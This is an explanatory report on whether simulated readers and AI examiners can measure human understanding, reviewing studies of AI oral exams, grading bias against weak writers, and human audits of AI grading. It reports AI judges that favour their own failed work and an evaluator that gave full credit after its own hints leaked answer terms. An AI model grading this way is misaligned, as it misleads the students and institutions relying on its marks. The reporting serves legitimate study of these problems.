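| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 91% | 89% | 73% | .10 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 94% | 93% | 92% | .01 |

The models mostly solved the problem again, whatever the teacher had told them. Prompting them to consider whether the feedback was relevant to their reasoning made little difference. If a developer tested an AI tutor with such models as students, the tutor would seem to teach well even if it never found out what they had misunderstood.

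More capable models can be worse at imitating schoolchildren. After irrelevant advice, the larger Llama model corrected itself 89% of the time and the smaller one 68%. But size can't be the only cause, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected itself more often than either.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The researchers gave them the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had to guess why the student had gone wrong. Real children also don't always behave like the ideal student in the formula. A child told only that 63 is wrong may look again and remember how to borrow. Training on examples of the ideal behaviour raised the score by up to .56, so models can learn to keep a mistake until someone addresses it. But another language model wrote the examples, so the trained models may still not respond as children do.

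### Giving people and models the same test

Researchers have to test both people and simulated readers to find out whether the simulated readers predict what people will learn. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both with GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. GPT-4 answered a yes-or-no question, and readers predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. In one case, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asked whether they could if someone changed the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

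The 28 human readers, all university students, got 61.4% of the predictions right without explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They always made their predictions without explanations first, so practice may account for part of either increase.

Explanations seemed to help the simulated readers far more, raising their accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models took an easier test. People had to guess even when they had no idea, whereas the models could decline to answer, and Hong and Roth counted declining as wrong. The effect is visible in the results for follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote, with its step-by-step explanations:

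| Simulated reader | Questions it answered | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of those it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (weaker) | 57% to 91% | 48% to 81% | 84% to 88% |
| GPT-4.1 (stronger) | 77% to 92% | 66% to 81% | 86% to 88% |

Each cell gives the figure without an explanation, then with one. The models improved mainly by answering more questions. If the weaker model had guessed at random whenever it declined to answer, it would have scored about 69% without explanations and 85% with them, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. The stronger model's gain would also have halved, from 15 points to about 7. Both of these smaller gains are still larger than the gain among people.

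The models' results also didn't show where explanations would help people. People gained most, 6 points, on follow-ups that added a relevant fact, such as asking whether an animal is a good pet "given that this animal is a large wild tiger". Both models gained least on that kind of question when they read GPT-4's explanations. The differences among the human gains are small and may be noise, so this is weak evidence that the models would mislead a developer, but it doesn't support using them as a guide either.

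Hong and Roth also compared individual predictions. The weaker model gave the same answer as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, which is little better than chance. With explanations, people were right 63% of the time and the model about 74% of the time on the full set of questions. Two readers with those scores would agree on roughly 56% of yes-or-no questions if their mistakes were unrelated.

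With explanations, the weaker model's agreement with people ranged from 82% on questions that added a fact to 30% on questions like the one about altered Oscars. People got only 40% of the latter right, so a model that predicts GPT-4 well on such questions has to disagree with people often, which can make it a poor substitute for them. The stronger model agreed with people no more often overall, at about 57%.

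### Controls

Poché and colleagues recommend several controls for simulated readers, and the other experiments suggest more:

- Test the reader without the explanation, and include many cases that the system gets wrong, since a reader can often predict its correct decisions by solving the problem itself.
- Include an explanation that should be useless, such as one that only reveals hidden labels. If it scores well, the test is rewarding something other than understanding.
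- Use several models and report each one separately. In Poché and colleagues' study, one of the four models reversed the pattern that the other three showed.
- Repeat the test often enough to get stable results, and report how large the gain is as well as whether it is statistically significant.
- Give models and people the same choices, including whether they may decline to answer.
- Choose unfamiliar material, so that the reader can't answer from memory.

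Earth's seasons would be poor material for testing whether a language model uses an explanation, because it can already explain them correctly without one. A teacher could instead write about an invented planet with an upright axis and a very long, narrow orbit, where distance from its star causes the seasons. A model that used her explanation would answer that the two hemispheres have summer together, whereas one that relied on facts about Earth would answer that they have opposite seasons. The teacher could then give the model a second text, about a tilted planet with a circular orbit, and check that its answers change. If they did, she would know that the model was using the text, but not how much a twelve-year-old would learn from it.

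Simulated readers have worked best when researchers also involved people. Shu and colleagues trained their model of a reader on about 21,000 human decisions about whether a person or a machine wrote a short post. Explanations optimised for that model raised other people's accuracy from 50% to 64%. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, and over several rounds of training people also found the solutions easier to judge. Shu and colleagues' model learned only how people judge who wrote a post, so a teacher who wanted a similar reader for explanations of the seasons would first have to collect many pupils' answers.

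## AI systems that examine a person's understanding

An AI system can question the real reader, as an oral examiner would, instead of simulating one. This costs far less than using human examiners. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a system at an Israeli university that examined 247 students in 546 sittings, for an average of at most $1.37 each in model fees. A human examiner would have needed about 146 hours for the interviews alone.

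At that price, a university could offer a certificate of understanding with every course. The scores behind the certificate would have to meet four requirements before anyone relied on it.

| The score should | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Predict what the person can later do without help | Set everyone a new task some weeks later and compare the results with the scores |
| Agree with expert examiners | Have experts mark the same answers without seeing the AI's marks, and correct for chance agreement |
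| Treat groups equally | Take people whom experts judge to understand equally well, and check whether the AI's marks differ by group |
| Resist coaching | Give some people practice in the examination's format but no teaching in the subject, and check that their scores barely rise |

People who failed the examination have to take the later task too. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the examiner failed people who would have done just as well as those who passed. Comparing groups' average marks isn't enough either, because one group may have had better teaching and understand more.

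The usual correction for chance is kappa, or *Cohen's kappa* in full, which researchers calculate like this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and an AI system each pass 90 of 100 students and give the same verdict on 88. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of students, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Each fails ten students, but only four students fail with both, so if the expert is right, the AI has wrongly passed six.

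For marks on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a two-mark disagreement four times as much as a one-mark disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of examiners. Its conventional threshold for good agreement is .80. Researchers also need to measure how well two experts agree, since we can hardly expect an AI system to match an expert more closely than another expert does.

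### A right answer for the wrong reason

Hariri and Chaudhary (2026), in *ProofPaths*, describe an AI interview designed to find out whether students understand their own solutions. Their example uses *least squares*, a method of fitting data by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. A student has to predict the numbers 1, 2 and 2 from two columns of data, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If she gives the columns weights a and b, her predictions are a, b and a + b, so she has to minimise

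(a − 1)² + (b − 2)² + (a + b − 2)²

The only answer is a = 2/3 and b = 5/3, and she gets it right. She also writes, correctly, that independent columns give a unique answer. Two columns are independent if neither is a multiple of the other. The system then works like this:

1. Three grading agents, which are language models with different instructions, mark the solution against the teacher's reference answer. They read one another's reviews and revise their scores, and the middle score becomes the grade.
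2. A separate interview agent, which doesn't receive the reference answer, picks a passage from the solution and asks about it. Here it asks why her formula gives a unique answer.
3. She replies that every sum of squares like this one has a single minimum. This is false, and the system labels her answer "partially understood".
4. The agent uses her reply to choose the next question. It asks whether her explanation would still hold if the first column appeared twice.
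5. She says no, and gives two sets of weights, (2/3, 5/3, 0) and (0, 5/3, 2/3), that produce the same predictions. The system labels this answer "understood".

With two copies of the first column, she can divide the weight of 2/3 between them however she likes, so there are infinitely many best answers. Her original explanation implied there could be only one. A marker who saw only her solution would have had no reason to doubt her, because she had written down the right condition.

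Hariri and Chaudhary wrote both sides of this exchange and its labels, and no student took part. Their published tests covered only the software's controls, in nine checks that used an invented algebra solution and scripted replies. The controls rejected a question that cited a nonexistent passage, but they accepted an irrelevant question because it cited a real one. They also accepted a review whose overall score was inconsistent with its marks for individual criteria. The controls worked as specified, but they can't ensure that an interview tests the right thing. Hariri and Chaudhary acknowledge that the labels still need calibrating against teachers' judgements.

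Even in a real interview, the final label would be debatable. Asking whether an explanation would "still" hold hints that it wouldn't. The student could hardly have produced two sets of weights by bluffing, but the question may have led her to work out the condition on the spot. If so, her answer would support certifying that she understands the condition now, but not that she understood it when she handed in her work.

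### What the scores predict

Sarne and colleagues let students use AI to write their programs. In a written interview, each student then had 16 minutes to answer three questions about specific lines of the program they had submitted. On one exercise, 99% of the programs scored at least 90 out of 100 on automatic tests, but the same students' interview scores ranged from 15 to 93. On the exercise chosen in advance for the main analysis, interview scores were almost uncorrelated with code quality (−.07) but correlated at .42 with students' average grades across their degree.

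That correlation doesn't show that the scores predict later performance, because the students had already completed 12 to 15 courses and their averages largely reflect earlier work, most of it unrelated to this subject. Writing quality might also explain part of the correlation, since a marker that rewarded good writing would tend to favour students with high grades. Longer answers got higher scores, and allowing for length reduced the correlation to .35, but the researchers didn't measure how well the students wrote.

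Sarne and colleagues didn't retest the students later, and neither did the teams who compared AI and human examiners at New York University and the University of Illinois. A follow-up test could ask students, a month after the interview, to change their own program without AI. If the interview measures understanding, students with high scores should manage this more often than students with low scores, even when their earlier grades were the same.

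The scores also varied a lot from one sitting to the next. When the same model marked a transcript again, its score hardly changed, but students' scores on two different exercises correlated at only .31. Human examiners did little better in another course, where scores on two five-minute oral examinations correlated at .34. Some of the variation must be real, since a student may understand one program better than another. If it were all error, a student would need about nine sittings for her average score to reach a reliability of .80, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability rises with repeated testing. Examining students twice on the same program would show how much of the variation is error.

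### AI and human examiners

At New York University, an AI system interviewed 73 undergraduates aloud about their projects and a business case. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) had three language models mark each transcript, then revise their assessments after reading one another's. Agreement among the models, measured by alpha, rose from .52 to .86 for the first group of students and from .65 to .90 for the second.

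Those final figures are less impressive than they look because, as Hariri and Chaudhary say of their own grading agents, models that have exchanged critiques no longer provide independent evidence. The models could also agree perfectly and all be wrong, just as three scales from the same faulty batch could all read two kilos too high.

The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 interviews in the first group. The instructor's marks were close to those of the most lenient model. After seeing the passages that the stricter models had cited, the instructor accepted most of their lower marks. The models may have noticed real weaknesses, or a generous mark may be hard to defend against detailed criticism. Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe the comparison as informal and say that proper validation would need experts to mark without seeing the models' grades.

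Sarne and colleagues did not have a human examiner mark the same interviews. Five students appealed against their interview scores, and the teaching assistants upheld all five appeals. Appeals are unlikely to reveal false passes, though, because few students appeal against marks that are too high.

### Students who understand but write badly

A more careful comparison with experts found a bias against students with weak language skills. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations in physics* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 explanations by ninth-graders in Hamburg. The students had to explain why an astronaut in space can't hear a colleague shouting until they press their helmets together. Space has no air to carry the sound, but the helmets can carry it.

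A trained expert scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for understanding and, separately, from 0 to 4 for language, ignoring spelling. A second expert scored about a third of them, and the two agreed very closely (alpha above .90 on both scales). The researchers then compared the scores for understanding with those of eleven AI scorers: two language models and nine classifiers trained on expert-scored answers.

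| Scorer | Same score as expert | Too low | Too high | Weighted kappa | Increase in odds of a low score, per point of language quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72.5% | 23.0% | 4.5% | .67 | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | .68 | 2.3 times |
| Nine classifiers | 67% to 78% | 6% to 15% | 12% to 19% | .53 to .68 | 1.3 to 3.9 times |

The last column compares explanations that the expert thought showed equal understanding. Suppose an explanation has a 20% chance of getting too low a score from GPT-4.1 and an 80% chance of getting the right one. If its language were one point worse, the chance of too low a score would rise to about 38%. The researchers had told both language models to ignore language quality.

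The bias ran in the same direction for all eleven scorers but was statistically significant for only five, with GPT-5-mini narrowly missing significance (p = .053). The study used a single physics question in German, and the expert also had to infer understanding from what students wrote. Earlier research found a similar bias among science teachers, so giving the marking back to teachers wouldn't necessarily remove it.

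Bias over writing style may matter less when an answer depends less on prose. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models on 180 student answers that varied in style but were equally correct in content. Some versions had grammatical mistakes, informal language or the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Style affected the marking of essays but made little difference in mathematics and programming. Telling the models to disregard style didn't solve the problem.

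An interview could help a student who writes badly, because the examiner can ask what she meant, but it could also make things worse for some students. One of the New York students said that the difficulty was sometimes expressing ideas in English under pressure, rather than the material. An examiner could reduce this problem by including questions that need only short answers, such as whether Oslo or Rome has more daylight in June.

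### Passing on the examiner's hints

AI examiners can also be too generous, especially when their questions give away part of the answer. Challen and Zilles (2026) tried a two-model system in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*. The *interviewer* talks to the student but doesn't have the marking guide. A hidden *evaluator* has the guide, updates the student's marks after every reply and tells the interviewer what to ask next. Students in an 11-person course made 41 attempts, none of which counted towards their grades.

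The evaluator gave the top grade to 20 of the 40 attempts it graded. When a different model, Claude Fable 5, marked the complete transcripts without seeing those grades, it gave the top grade to only two. The researchers then had the evaluator's own model, GPT-5.2, mark the complete transcripts. GPT-5.2 agreed exactly with Claude Fable 5 on 65% of them, but both agreed with the original grades on only about a third. The difference therefore came mainly from marking during the conversation rather than from the choice of model.

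The marking guide gave full credit only for points that students raised without specific prompting. For example, a student describing the Turing test should mention the participants without being asked who takes part, since that question reveals what she left out. The evaluator often gave full credit even when the interviewer had asked such a question.

To reproduce the fault, Challen and Zilles simulated a student who knew everything but volunteered nothing. Under the guide, this student should have received at most the second-highest grade, but the evaluator gave it the highest. The evaluator's instructions to the interviewer had included terms from the reference answer. The simulated student did know the material, so this wasn't strictly a false pass, but a student who knew very little could have repeated the same terms.

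The 18 extra top grades may not have been mistakes. The two researchers marked ten of the transcripts themselves, without seeing the AI's grades, and gave the same grade to only six. One of them was more lenient than both models that had marked the complete transcripts. Before the course, the system had given the lowest grade to six simulated students who tried tricks such as inventing facts confidently or asking for the answers. It seems to have been better at resisting obvious tricks than at detecting its own hints.

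There is less evidence that AI examiners pass students just for writing well. In Feser and Tschisgale's study, neither language model was more likely to score an explanation too high when it was well written. Two of the nine classifiers were. For each extra point of language quality, their odds of giving too high a score rose 2.3 and 2.6 times.

Predictable questions can also lead to false passes, because students can prepare answers. In New York, Ipeirotis and Rizakos told the AI to choose one of eight business cases at random. At first it chose the same case, about the property company Zillow, in six of seven interviews, so students could have told their friends what to expect. The researchers solved this by having ordinary code make the choice. In Sarne and colleagues' course, students who retook an interview typically gained 11 points, but this doesn't show that practice helps. Many had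 retaken it because of a low score, and a score that was low partly through bad luck will tend to rise next time. To test whether practice helps, the researchers would have needed to choose at random who got to practise.

### Can a system certify understanding it may lack?

An AI examiner may not understand the subject it is testing, and in 2025 there was good evidence for this worry. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. When they only had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the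 time for guessing. This last result is the most worrying for an examiner, which has to judge whether a student's example is a good one.

The researchers called this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that a short test works for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. A model may go wrong in ways that no person does, and a test designed for people can miss those mistakes.

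Those seven models are now old. In 2026, AI systems proved famous theorems, which takes far more than reciting definitions. But newer models still vary as judges, as GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B did in Arunkumar's study, so a university would have to test the model it planned to use.

A stronger reply is that an examination needs to be valid, whether or not the examiner understands anything. A thermometer doesn't understand heat, but doctors rely on it because its readings match patients' temperatures. A certificate based on an AI system's scores is useful if the scores predict what students can do, match experts' judgments, are fair to different groups and are hard to raise through coaching. The student is human, so questions that reveal human misunderstandings will still work on her. AI can also help find those misunderstandings. In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026)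 had language models describe medical students' misconceptions using the lectures, the quiz questions and the students' answers, and experts rated the descriptions as excellent.

Mancoridis and colleagues' argument implies that an AI marker needs a much wider trial than a human one. A university can try out a new human marker on a few sample answers because it knows roughly what mistakes human markers make. The trial of an AI marker needs to include nonsense that sounds expert and correct answers reached in unusual ways, and the university would have to repeat it after every change to the system. When Challen and Zilles changed only the rule for when to stop asking questions, their weaker simulated students got different grades.

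### Should the author of an explanation examine its reader?

A student may learn a subject from a chatbot and then take an examination marked by the same model. One objection is that language models sometimes favour their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then checked the verdicts by running the programs. They also asked models to judge medical advice, and compared those verdicts with the majority verdict of five models. For each judge, the table gives the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed work, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passed failed work from unrelated models.

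| Judge | Programs | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 times | 0.9 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 times | 0.9 times |

GPT-5 judged 97% of the program tests correctly, so its figure of 20 comes from comparing errors that were rare overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the five models that supplied the medical reference, which may hide some of the model's bias. In a separate test of whether models had followed instructions, a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

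Some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. A model that answers a question wrongly may also misjudge other answers to it, probably because the question is hard for that model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allowed for this by comparing how often judges preferred their own bad answers with how often they preferred another model's equally bad answers to the same questions. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the bias that earlier methods had measured, though about half the results were still statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models than Pombal and colleagues, who report that the bias persists after allowing for difficulty.

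Using a different model as the examiner may not solve the problem. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that language models rated their own feedback to students higher than experts did, and rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than experts did. It also cites evidence that models prefer text resembling what they have learned to write, whoever wrote it. A student who repeats a chatbot's phrases might benefit from this preference even if another company's model marks her answer.

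None of these experiments involved students who had learned from a model's explanation. A direct test would randomly assign students to explanations by one of two models, then have both models and experts mark every student's answers without being told which model's explanations the student had read. If each model gave higher marks than the experts did only to students who had read its own explanations, the objection would be right.

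Even without favouritism, an AI examiner could wrongly pass a student if it shares a mistake with the chatbot that taught her. If a chatbot tells a student that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, and the same model then examines her without a reference answer, it may well mark that explanation as correct. An examiner with a reference answer from a reliable source would be less likely to accept it. That examiner could also ask about something the chatbot's explanation left out, such as why Sydney is warm in December.

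## What human judgement of comprehensibility can be used for

An AI examiner may pass students who have learned a chatbot's mistakes, so people still have to check the examiner's grading. They can do this, and a few other jobs, without treating the feeling that everything makes sense as proof of understanding.

| Job | What the person decides | What she must be able to tell | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
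| Reject an explanation | Whether any qualified reader can follow it | Whether the difficulty is in the text or in her own background | The wrong people read it, or others take the rejection to mean that the claim is false |
| Mark a step | Where she stopped following | Which sentence doesn't follow from what came before | The flaw came earlier, and she accepted it |
| Check a formal question | Whether it is the question she meant to ask | Which cases the formal version allows | She checks only the case she had in mind |
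| Choose among verified explanations | Which one to give to readers | Which one they will learn from | She picks the one she likes best |
| Audit an AI examiner | Whether the people it passed have understood | Understanding from fluent repetition | She makes the same mistakes as the examiner, or defers to it |

### Explanations that lose their readers

If ten number theorists study an explanation of a theorem and none can follow it, the explanation has failed for number theorists, though the theorem may still be true. If 17 million lines of Lean code proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could accept the proof and still reasonably reject the code as an explanation.

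One reader's failure to understand an explanation is weak evidence that it is unclear, because she may lack the background. Her success is also weaker evidence of clarity than she may think. The National Academies' *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes a form of egocentrism in which people don't realise that a text they understand may not be clear to others. An editor therefore needs several readers, and she should decide who is qualified before they start, because an explanation can't fail if she counts only the people who say they can follow it. She could choose people who have passed a test on the background it requires.

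Readers help an author more by marking where they got lost than by only saying that they did. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent* suggests that improving a consent document should start with identifying the passages readers find hard. AI systems can also use such marks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model given texts with planted errors repaired about 82% of them without feedback and 91% with a short reply about the error. A model also wrote those replies, so the result shows that accurate marks are useful but doesn't measure how often readers can provide them.

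The mark has to be specific. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions, such as which smart lock to buy. Some answers contained a paragraph that broke a requirement the person had been given, such as installation within a week. People who noticed the problem accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who noticed nothing. This suggests that vague doubts rarely lead to action. It doesn't prove that asking for a specific mark would help everyone, because the people who found the fault may have been more careful.

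Readers also leave many faults unmarked. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), professional analysts reviewed the written requirements for a piece of software. Failed automatic tests pointed to 45% of the requirements the analysts had not flagged. The odds were four times as high for flagged requirements, which implies a rate of about 77%. The 45% is a reason not to treat an unmarked passage as sound, but it doesn't measure how many faults the analysts missed, because the comparison used incomplete excerpts.

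An assistant's manner can also reduce the number of marks. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people who had first answered the assistant's questions about their preferences were more satisfied with its advice, but they spent less time checking it and accepted more faulty answers.

In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) propose labelling each statement in an AI system's answer by how it relates to its source, so that readers know where to look. For example, the answer to a question about a company's revenue may be a direct quotation, but saying whether the company is doing well requires a judgement that no sentence in the source contains. The label would show readers this difference. The researchers haven't yet tested whether such labels help.

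### Is confusion better evidence than clarity?

To compare how well readers say they understand with whether they are right, researchers need to record both. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) describes a simple method in which people read a short program, write down what it will print and say how certain they are. This distinguishes readers who are confused but right from those who are confident but wrong.

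A study of vocabulary by Was (2014), in *Discrimination in measures of knowledge monitoring accuracy*, allows a direct comparison. About 360 students said whether they knew each of 50 words, then picked a synonym for each from five options. On average:

| Student's report | Right on the test | Wrong on the test |
|---|---|---|
| "I know it" | 17.9 words | 7.8 words |
| "I don't know it" | 8.9 words | 15.2 words |

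"I don't know it" was a better guide than "I know it" once we correct for guessing, since a student who doesn't know a word still has a one in five chance of guessing it. With that correction, "I don't know it" was right about 79% of the time and "I know it" about 62%. Without it, "I don't know it" was right 63% of the time and "I know it" 70%.

Students didn't know most of the words, so "I don't know it" would have been right more often than "I know it" even if they had answered at random. The likelihood ratio, which corrects for this, is 2.7 for "I don't know it" and 2.2 for "I know it", so reports of ignorance were slightly better evidence.

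The difference seems much larger when readers check whether a text makes sense. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) asked people to judge whether each sentence of a short story was consistent with everything before it. In one story, a character sees some men playing cards, and a later sentence says they were playing chess. Readers missed at least 40% of such contradictions, even though looking for them was their only task. Adding a picture of the earlier scene didn't help.

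Frick and Schüler used estimates from an earlier study by Singer and colleagues to plan their first experiment. Those estimates imply that a typical reader objects to about 55% of contradictory sentences and only 4.5% of consistent ones. A reader is therefore about 12 times as likely to object to a contradictory sentence as to a consistent one, but only about twice as likely to raise no objection to a consistent sentence as to a contradictory one.

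Even an objection with a ratio of 12 is often mistaken if contradictions are rare. If one sentence in 50 contradicts an earlier one, only about 20% of the sentences a reader objects to will be contradictory. An objection is still a good reason to reread the sentence, because rereading takes little time. Wrongly accepting a reader's report that everything is clear may do much more harm, for example if an examiner then certifies the reader to teach.

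These readers were reporting contradictions. General confusion is harder to interpret, because a reader can be confused without being able to say what is wrong. In *Making sense of confusion*, Dowd, Araujo and Mazur (2015) asked physics students at Harvard how confusing they found each reading assignment. More confused students did somewhat worse on questions about the reading, with correlations of −.24 in one semester and −.37 in the next. But confusion wasn't significantly related to their final grades. Among second-semester students who were equally confident and had done equally well on the questions, the more confused ones tended to get slightly higher grades. Dowd and colleagues suggest that some of them were confused because they had noticed that the reading conflicted with what they already believed. A teacher shouldn't fail a student for being confused, or assume that a student with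 no questions has understood.

Errors that confuse nobody are the hardest to catch through readers' complaints. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined an AI system's feedback on statistics exams. Students should quickly notice if the system rejects "0.30€" because the expected answer was "30 cents". They are less likely to notice a fluent explanation that treats an ordered scale, such as small, medium and large, as a set of unordered categories. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that an AI system's feedback is correct when more of its mistakes are of this second kind.

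### Checking that the question is the right one

A proof checker takes the formal statement as given, so somebody has to decide whether it means what people intended. Many researchers have assumed that formal statements are easy for people to check because every symbol has a definite meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made similar claims about one family of notations. None of the papers had tested the claims on people other than the authors.

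They then ran a test with 62 people. Each saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a formal set of rules for one team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. For example, a rule that a player must reach the flag within 20 moves isn't enough, because it allows plans in which she never brings the flag home. Participants could say that the rules guaranteed a win, that they allowed a loss, or that no plan could satisfy them.

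Participants were right 45% of the time about whether a set of rules guaranteed a win. Half of the sets did, so someone who approved every set would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve, and when the rules allowed a loss they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

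Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of what a formal statement allows, though they haven't tested this. Suppose a council wants a plan in which nobody waits more than 30 minutes for an ambulance, but the formal version limits only the average wait. A councillor might read the formula and approve it. A computer could instead show her an extreme plan that the formula allows, in which four equally busy districts wait 15 minutes and a fifth waits 90. The average is 30 minutes, and she would see at once that this isn't what she meant, even if she can't read the notation.

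This method fails if the computer shows her only typical cases, or if the troublesome case depends on something the model omits. If the model has no information about steep roads or winter ice, no example will show her that they are missing.

### Choosing among verified explanations

Choosing between two explanations is safer when a reliable check has shown that both are correct. A poor choice may then waste the reader's time, but it won't teach her something false, such as that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. The check has to cover the text she will read, so if a model rewrites a checked explanation to make it more readable, someone must check the new version.

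People can reasonably choose an explanation for themselves by taste, since they are more likely to finish one they like. Choosing for others this way is riskier. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to prefer rules written in English to formulas or decision trees, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. A teacher with two correct explanations of the seasons would do better to give each one to half the class and ask both halves about Oslo and Rome.

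### Should people accept only what they can understand?

A stricter policy would be to accept a result only if people can understand why it holds. This would exclude many true and useful results. Mathematicians could not yet use the Riemann hypothesis. Doctors could not have prescribed aspirin between 1899, when it went on sale, and the 1970s, when pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain.

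People also rely constantly on experts whose judgements they couldn't make themselves. The mathematician Wen Yang defends this reliance in a November 2026 essay, *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, citing the philosopher John Hardwig. Hardwig argues that we can reasonably rely on someone's judgement when we have good reason to believe she has the relevant evidence.

Accepting a result only if readers understand it would make acceptance depend on which readers are chosen. A result might become unacceptable when the one specialist required to understand it retires, and little of modern medicine would qualify if most adults had to understand it. Whoever picks the readers could influence the decision, and authors would have a motive to leave out true but difficult details.

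The case for requiring comprehensibility is much stronger when people have to live with a decision and may need to change it. Yang imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts. Software has checked a proof that, under the model's assumptions, no plan that meets its requirements costs less. Residents of some districts reject the plan because they would have to wait far too long for service.

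The proof shows that the plan is the cheapest one that meets the requirements, but they are objecting to the requirements, so the proof doesn't answer them. It would help them much more to know what was considered in making the plan, what was left out and what would happen if the requirements changed than to study the proof. Experts could then add a limit on how long any district may wait and use AI to find out whether any plan can meet it. If there aren't enough resources, everyone can compare the cost of adding more with the effects of relaxing another requirement.

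Under what Yang calls "revisable epistemic control", people act on judgements they have reason to accept now, but keep practical ways to question and revise them. This answers the objection that waiting for everyone to understand would delay urgent decisions, because the council can start the service while residents challenge the plan.

The council could also mislead people by calling the plan "the best" when the proof shows only that it is the cheapest. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, calls this *standing substitution*. A result passes a genuine but limited check, and people then treat it as support for a stronger claim without any new evidence. Jing's example is a historical report whose citations are all accurate but whose main causal claim merely repeats another historian's. An employer can make the same mistake with a certificate by taking a pass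 on one chapter as proof that someone understands the subject.

A sensible condition for the service plan would therefore cover its assumptions, requirements and consequences, but not its proof. The council should test whether its explanation works by asking a sample of residents which districts would wait longer if the budget fell, instead of asking residents to sign a form saying that they understand. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a survey of 275 adults in Romania, compared people's ratings of how well they understood a medical consent scenario with their scores on questions about it. The average score was 6.81 out of 8, but the correlation between ratings and scores was only .35.

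Someone might abuse such a condition by claiming not to understand a plan she merely dislikes. The council can guard against this by making approval depend on how the sample as a whole does, so that no single resident has a veto. Understanding a plan also isn't enough to change it. As Yang points out, residents need an institution that has the authority to respond and gives them a substantive answer.

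### Auditing an AI examiner

Suppose an AI system examines 100 readers, 60 of whom understood the material. The system passes 90% of those 60 and 20% of the other 40.

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have understood | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Have not understood | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Eight of the 62 passes, or about 13%, are false passes. The university that runs the examination sees only the bottom row, so it can't calculate this figure. It has to ask experts to examine some of the people who passed.

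With 62 passes, the experts could examine everyone. If 10,000 people took the examination with the same results, there would be 6,200 passes, and the experts could examine 300 of them chosen at random. They should find about 39 false passes, which gives an estimate of 13%. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/300) ≈ 0.04

where p is the estimated share and n is the size of the sample. The true share is therefore probably between 9% and 17%. A sample of 30 with four false passes would give the same estimate, but the true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 31%. The sample has to be random, because people who appeal or whose answers look suspicious aren't typical.

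Now suppose the experts find no false passes in 300. The true rate need not be zero. If it is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

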